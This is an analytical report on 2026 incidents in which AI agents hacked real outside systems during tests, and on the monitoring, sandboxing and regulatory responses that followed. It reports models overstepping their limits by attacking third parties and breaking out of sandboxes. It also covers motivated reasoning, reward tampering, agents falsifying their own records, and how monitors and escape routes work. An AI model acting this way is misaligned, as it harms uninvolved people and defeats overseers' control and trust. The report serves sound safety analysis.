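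Other testers also checked their records. METR (2026) said on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Outsiders described the UK incident in ways that placed responsibility differently. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026), which directs attention to the people running the test. The security expert Bruce Schneier used the phrase "genie behavior" (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), which directs attention to the model and suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted.

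Anthropic was at first closer to the first view. On July 30 it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. When the UK institute disclosed its incident, Anthropic still focused on testing, saying that a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

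By August 31 Anthropic was blaming both a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The first alignment failure was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the faulty set-up had contributed, since it had given the models false information about their connection.

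In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written, and that it now considered the Mythos 5 case especially worrying. A company has an interest in blaming a test environment rather than a model it sells, so this revision is more credible than the original explanation.

### What a faulty test explains

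The faulty connection made the Anthropic incidents possible. The same behaviour on a closed network would have harmed nobody. The connection also helps to explain why every case Anthropic found came from environments built by one partner.

Broken tasks also explain part of the models' behaviour. The early version of Opus 4.6 could neither finish its task nor quit. In the original run, the research model found that its target was gone and looked elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the run and gave the model a permitted way to end a broken task, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone.

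Opus 4.7 seems to have needed clearer rules, and a sentence in the original prompt might well have prevented this incident. The model had identified the company it was attacking as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged the company's participation. In replays of one stage of the attack, it went on to engage with the company's site about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement involved only reading. A direct message from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

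Faulty tasks explain less of what happened in the UK. In some runs, the prompt mistakenly led the agent to think that the task could not be solved within the rules. But UK AISI found that agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction.

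In the same tests, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in one run out of 79. The comparison is imperfect because the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly, and a weaker model may get stuck before it can do harm. Still, a bad set-up alone probably would not produce such a large gap.

### Whether Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, in which case better evidence should have stopped it. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs.

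When Anthropic added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Knowing that a target was real therefore changed the model's behaviour, but it would still put other people's systems at risk while any doubt remained.

The model also judged poorly whether the system was real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real after only about 1% of its actions. It evidently could read the evidence correctly but did not do so once it had a plan to protect.

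*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test by the UK institute. The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work, made just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

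Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead with an attack that they said would cause harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it held back partly because it noticed that someone might be testing its alignment. Mythos 5 gave bad reasons more often than any other model. For instance, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI.

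One weakness of these replays is that they start after the model has chosen what to do, so they partly measure how hard it is to make the model change its plan. A model that starts with clear limits may behave better than one that learns of them halfway through an attack. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a rule stated only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, may lose its effect.

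Anthropic's training records are another reason to look for causes beyond the test environment. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these exercises because staff found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with a wider set of them had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model. Irregular's misconfigured network did not cause that difference. However, Anthropic has not found a single root cause, and milder forms of such reasoning did not become more common during training.

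### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

The fairest test would start each run from the beginning and vary the set-up and the model independently. In half the runs, the agent would get a solvable task, a true description of its network and a clear statement of what was off limits. In the other half, the set-up would have the same faults as in July. Several models would attempt both versions on a closed network that imitated the internet.

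If faulty tests were the whole problem, all the models should respect the limits in the sound version and break them at similar rates in the faulty one. If Mythos 5 itself was the problem, it should break them more often than the others in both. More likely, both contribute, and faulty tests make every model break the limits more often, Mythos 5 more than most. Anthropic's simulated exercises cover only the faulty version, because none had a solution within the rules. The closest evidence for the sound version comes from the UK runs in which Mythos 5 had a proper solution available and still went out of bounds, but there were few of these runs and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

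Even in a well-designed experiment, researchers can't let a model attack real people, so a model that says its surroundings are simulated will be right. In Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action after stating that both the systems and the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

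In July, Mythos 5 excused its actions by claiming that the companies were imaginary, but they were real. So although one could reasonably argue that harming an imaginary company isn't misconduct, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model writes that it knows it is in one.

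## August to December 2026: companies restrict their own staff and tests

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic kept running hacking tests with the filters off. They mostly ended exemptions that accurate measurement had never required, such as tests without live monitoring and sandboxes with a route to the internet. They also reduced the standing access of staff and software. Some changes took effect within weeks, while others were still plans when the companies announced them.

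The table shows how far the changes had got at OpenAI by November and at Anthropic by the end of August.

| Exemption | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests without live monitoring | In place: monitoring of all internal use with tools | In place: a live check on its own hacking tests and on high-risk training. Planned: an updated check for some training that was still paused |
| Routes from a sandbox to the internet | In place: training without live internet access, behind network barriers | In place: a default block on outgoing traffic, stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests |
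| Standing access | In place: fewer standing privileges in research systems | In place: fewer people and programs with access to systems that hold weights or customer data |
| Staff use of agents with weaker protections | In place: a safety review before staff can use a model | Planned: controls to stop staff from doing this by accident |

### Live monitoring and the 30-minute rule

In July, OpenAI had no monitor reading the reasoning of the agents in its hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company made monitoring compulsory in August for all tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability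 in the company's safety framework. It then extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The monitor works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, which is practical because they use little compute. Only the runs they flag as suspicious go to larger AI systems, which use more compute to check the model's actions and any readable reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

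OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff must show that an alarm is false to let a test continue. On June 27, on-call staff let a hacking test continue despite a real alarm, which they could not have shown to be false. The one-hour limit would also have been short enough on July 19, when agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

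The rule works only if somebody answers the alert. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests automatically when staff did not respond. Its plan of action listed this and several other unfinished tools under "Changes made", so a quick reader could easily have thought the work was further along than it was.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a large AI system is hard to stop because it runs across many computers and has no single off switch. By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models also stop. A model that reaches the internet now triggers an automatic pause.

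Anthropic's new check leaves less to human judgement. It looks for a model that probes its test environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects any of this behaviour, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm spoils one run, a small loss in a test of hundreds of runs.

If a monitor interrupts tasks during training, the model could learn to avoid the monitor while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic said it had modified the training version of its check so that the model would have no incentive to do this, but did not explain how.

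In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This was a clear improvement on July, when the monitoring missed the whole intrusion at Hugging Face. But the model still got this access two months after OpenAI began rebuilding its sandboxes, and OpenAI does not claim that the sandboxes are now impossible to breach.

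In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so monitoring may become less reliable.

### Routes to the internet

In July, OpenAI's sandboxes relied on one shared program for their isolation, and the agents broke into it. OpenAI based its new design on the assumption that agents will break into such a program again. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and an independent set surrounds the whole computing cluster, so breaking into a single program should not be enough to get out. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service. If a task needs web material, the model may use only a service that stores copies of it.

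OpenAI is also setting tripwires, which are fake targets similar to the fake weights Anthropic planned in 2024. No legitimate job would touch a tripwire, so it should produce few false alarms, but it catches only intruders who touch it.

Anthropic did most of its network hardening before the July disclosures. In early April it saw that its staff were using agents on a scale its old methods could not handle, and that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, retired old and shared internal services, and required its remaining services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

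These measures did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, because they happened on machines that the testing firm Irregular had set up. Anthropic had tightened the systems it controlled but, by its own account, had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. In August, Meta disclosed a similar failure in which a model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

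### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new practices that it also follows. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection must stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check both conditions before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

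Two of the other practices address what went wrong in the summer. Testers should confirm that each task is solvable, and the prompt should phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model may take the internet it finds for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

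Some tests need a live connection. For these, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its task. That is the right question, but it still allows the arrangement that failed at the UK AI Security Institute, where the connection was deliberately open.

At first, the practices also did not cover a larger group, the companies that use Mythos 5 to defend their own software. Their model has no hacking filters either, and Anthropic was still developing rules for them at the end of August.

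### Standing access and staff agents

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the weights became. If each account has an independent 0.1% yearly risk of compromise, as the earlier calculation assumed, cutting 1,000 accounts to 500 would lower the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 63% to 39%.

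OpenAI is less specific about its reduction. Its August post mentions fewer standing privileges and fewer shared services in its research environment, but not access to weights. These changes respond to the events of July, when agents exploited a shared login and a shared service. They would do less to stop an engineer who already has permission to copy a model.

Anthropic was also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. Such accidents are probably more common than deliberate violations, and a default that is hard to get wrong would have helped with the setting that removed filters and records for its contractors. But the description of the controls does not cover an employee who weakens the protections on purpose. To guard against that, Anthropic would need a second approver or an alarm that the employee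 could not switch off.

At OpenAI, a model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the research environment. The company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. If the model passes, staff may connect it to the internet and to company systems. OpenAI therefore applies the strictest containment while it knows least about a model, and relies much more on alignment and monitoring after the review.

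### What the changes cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer and stopped training again in September. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs were waiting to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, but the restrictions still delayed some of the work meant to make models safer, because that work used the same systems.

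Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI later held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The pauses reduced OpenAI's total computing use much less than its use for Astra-class models. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

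These percentages imply that overall computing use fell by a little over 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell from roughly 390 units to 381. OpenAI gave up time on its most capable models but left hardly any chips idle. A pause like this slows one project but may not slow the company.

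During the spring effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left model training for a while to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of these environments were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

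In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, although it supported a coordinated way for the whole industry to do so, The Next Web reported. But in September Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, quote Chen as blaming OpenAI's missing controls as well as models that had improved faster than expected.

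### Correct alarms that reviewers dismissed

Better monitoring produces more alarms, which people can misjudge. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person then decided whether each flag was right. In some cases the reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

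Some of the flawed environments let a model earn its reward by cheating, and others contained tasks that it could not complete honestly. Flaws of this kind can affect a model's behaviour. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

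Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to find out how much harm such environments can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of its developer and other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly.

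The experiment used only flawed environments, while a real model also trains on many sound ones, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Anthropic thinks the flaws it missed may have contributed to the summer's incidents but does not consider them the only cause. Either way, a reviewer who approved a flawed environment was making a safety decision, even if it felt routine.

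Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects environment builders to help make the monitors more precise. That should reduce false alarms, but the builders have an interest in getting their own work back into training, so they should not have the final say.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule could create the same pressure. Every alarm that staff cannot explain stops somebody's experiment, so a tired engineer may find it easier to call the alarm false. The word "conclusively" in the rule and the involvement of three teams give some protection. A better check would be for someone else to re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms later and count how many were real. If many were, the problem is the reviewers or the time limit, and a more sensitive monitor will not solve it.

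Since September, any OpenAI employee has also been able to flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for review by the safety and alignment teams. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer. Employees who think a case should be made public can go to senior leadership if they are overruled.

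This would have been useful in May, when one team saw agents exchanging messages but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of it. But the procedure mainly governs what OpenAI tells the public. An employee who sees something dangerous also needs to know who can stop the run that day.

### Whether safety research needs unfiltered models

In late September Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that safeguards are often missing inside AI companies. Chan said models in internal use had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He thought running them with hacking safeguards off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he did not name one (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). He also argued that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the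 model.

The companies have a good reason to reduce safeguards when they test dangerous abilities, since filters would distort the results. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives this reason again for the reduced safeguards in the July tests. Anthropic also needs models that will attack a sandbox if it wants to find the sandbox's weaknesses before another model does.

Some research requires a model that is actually unsafe. Anthropic had to train a model in flawed environments to learn what they do to it, but it did not have to give that model access to a real computer. Another AI system simulated the result of every command the model gave, so the company servers it attacked did not exist. The researchers removed the safeguards inside the model but kept very strict limits on what it could access.

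That method can make measurements less reliable, since imitated servers may not behave like real ones and a capable model may notice the difference. It would be a poor way to test whether a model can break into a particular piece of software. But many questions about a model's behaviour don't need real software, and researchers could use this kind of simulation by default to study them.

Chan's broader complaint is harder to answer, because the case for unfiltered models covers only tests and experiments with a stated question. In routine company work, an agent with missing safeguards may have access to valuable systems, and nobody learns anything from the risk. Almost any job at an AI company can count as research, so an exemption for "research" would cover nearly everyone. An exemption that names the experiment, the safeguard removed and the end date would be much narrower, and reviewers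 could check whether staff had kept to it.

Chan also called the AI tools that investigators had used to examine agents' records "super, super unreliable". Both companies now depend on AI systems to watch other AI systems, so this matters for the remedies as well as the investigations. Chan and Manning had just published a paper on automated AI research whose other contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so the two are not hostile outsiders.

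### A hidden recorder and an uninvited security test

While the companies were restricting agents, two cases in the autumn involved more traditional spying and intrusion. In late September, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal authorities arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9 and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

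Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room and had used a productivity tool to look up OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials described an effort to record sensitive discussions about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

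If they are, the plan required little more than an ordinary employee's access. Limits on weights and outgoing data do not stop someone from recording a conversation, the type of loss that RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights warned about. OpenAI did find the device quickly, about two days after the date it believes someone installed it.

In the other case, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.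 Both accounts appear in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026).

The two sides agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about how serious it was and whether it was legitimate research. According to Anthropic, the separation between its business systems and its models held, which is what its spring effort was supposed to achieve and matters more than the embarrassment. But a breach of business systems can still put models at risk, because internal messages can help an attacker work out who approves access to weights and how to impersonate them. The entry was through third-party software, so, as in the July incidents, Anthropic had a weakness in something that another company supplied.

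### Keeping a model inside the company

Despite the new safeguards, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, Axios reported on November 24 in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

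Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about this. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but does little to stop an employee with bad intentions or a model that breaks out of a test. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

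If an internal model writes code and runs experiments on the company's systems for a year before anyone outside the company sees it, it has had a year of the access that containment is meant to limit. Fewer people would notice a problem during that time, since customers and independent researchers often find faults that a developer has missed.

A company that holds models back therefore needs to run its safety checks earlier. OpenAI's review before staff use partly does this. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

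## August to December 2026: who outside the companies may look in

A safety case written by OpenAI would still be OpenAI's account of its own work. To check it, an outsider has to read internal records, question staff and sometimes run the model, all of which require privileged access. In the summer of 2026, the companies decided who got that access and on what terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research agreed with the company to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because the early data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice.

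The agreement limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, but OpenAI had an interest in seeing the benchmark share the blame.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the requested period as July 7 to 13. Either way, the investigators did not examine the first message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own research systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned repairs. Outsiders could therefore study what the agents did,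 but not why OpenAI had run them with so little monitoring or whether the repairs would work.

METR had recently listed what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The table compares that list with what OpenAI provided.

| Access METR wanted | Access at OpenAI |
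|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining with some data removed, for the deepest investigations | Outside the agreed questions |

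The missing model was the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has broken out of a test is sensible containment, but it also ruled out replays, from which Anthropic had learned a great deal about its own incidents. OpenAI could perhaps have run the prototype on an isolated machine and let the investigators send it requests without seeing its weights.

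OpenAI also chose the records. It picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have made attackers seem more typical than they were. On the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They could check the company's selection this way only because they had the message board as well as the transcripts.

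Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment. Sol had taken part in the attack itself, and its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines could have avoided both problems but would have been less capable.

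### Whether the investigation was independent

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something was missing. Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research prototype, information the company withheld as intellectual property. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

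Critics argued that an investigation under these conditions was not independent, and that no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI had set the questions and could edit the answers. It could also decline to invite METR and Redwood next time, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with it. One critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others accepted much of this criticism but still thought the report was far better than a company account alone. Wijk and colleagues called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

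The report's contents give some support to the second view. It contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it disclosed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A company determined to control what the public learned would probably have resisted both more strongly. But the critics are right about the limits on the questions, because a forbidden question, unlike a redaction, leaves no visible mark in the report. The report is good evidence about what the agents did during one week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI.

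The investigators did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. They therefore did not test the report's claims, such as the claim that current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

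### What the law requires

Few laws would have given outsiders more access than OpenAI chose to offer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. It was often unclear whether the rules covered internal use, assessments took place at fixed points while internal models kept changing, and regulators could not independently find out what a company was running.

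California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of these assessments. They must also review their assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", so each company decides for itself when a research model that a few staff use has become an internal product. OpenAI's prototype could plausibly count as either.

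New York's RAISE Act, adopted in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions and leaves the same word undefined. It also creates a register, and large developers must renew their entries every two years. The state will therefore know which companies to ask, but the register does not show which models they use internally.

Both laws require only summaries of test results, and neither gives the state a way to verify the summaries. An official who suspected that a summary was too favourable would have little to compare it with.

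Reporting deadlines help only after a company recognises an incident. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within about two days of discovering it, so neither of the longer deadlines would have changed much. It had lost far more time between May and July, when staff saw the agents' messages but did not understand how serious they were.

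California also protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel for their concerns. Kwon and Casper note that the protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another job who noticed agents exchanging messages might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law.

The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper read this as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products.

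The law is less clear about the general-purpose models inside those systems, because the duties that apply to them start when a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service. On that reading, most internal agents would be covered. Yet Kwon and Casper also conclude that, for models that stay inside a company, regulators would not receive the detailed reports that the EU's code of practice requires, because those reports also depend on placing the model on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Until a regulator or court settles this, a company can choose the reading it prefers.

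The European code deals better with change because it requires developers to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example after it gains new tools or more computing power. But the developer decides what is material. If a company trains an internal model a little further every day and connects it to one new system a week, each step may look minor even though the model is far more capable by the end of the quarter.

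Illinois legislators have since passed a bill, SB 315, that would require independent audits. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies this requirement as the bill's distinguishing feature. In June 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An auditor could compare a company's summary with its records, which neither the California nor the New York law provides for, but audits would be less useful for models that change between visits.

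Third Way's *Check Before Launch* noted that federal vetting was voluntary in 2026. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition objected that voluntary transparency reached only as far as companies allowed. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hiring auditors doesn't guarantee them full access. The outside investigators OpenAI brought in that July could not run the model that did most of the damage.

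### What the federal bills would let officials see

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also shown lawmakers its own draft. The four proposals differ widely in who would inspect a company and what information would reach officials.

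| Proposal | Who would examine the company | What would reach an official |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside it | First-hand test results, before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evidence for approving or refusing a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations | Incident reports, verifiers' reports and reports on the risks of internal use |
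| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Warnings of certain imminent risks |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An evaluator inside a company would not have to wait for the company to describe its internal models, which would directly address the problem that regulators don't know what to ask for. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of their AI research.

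Even so, testing a model before internal deployment requires knowing when deployment begins. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in May, while the research prototype was still in training. An evaluator who received each model only when staff were ready to use it could have arrived too late. The bill would work better if evaluators could also watch training runs and dangerous-capability tests.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, these measures would begin in July 2028, more than a year after the earliest date at which Anthropic thinks its systems might automate much of AI research.

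In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The MONITOR Act, which he introduced in December, relies on private verification organisations, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Because this requirement applies to releases, it would give officials the least control over models that a company never intends to release.

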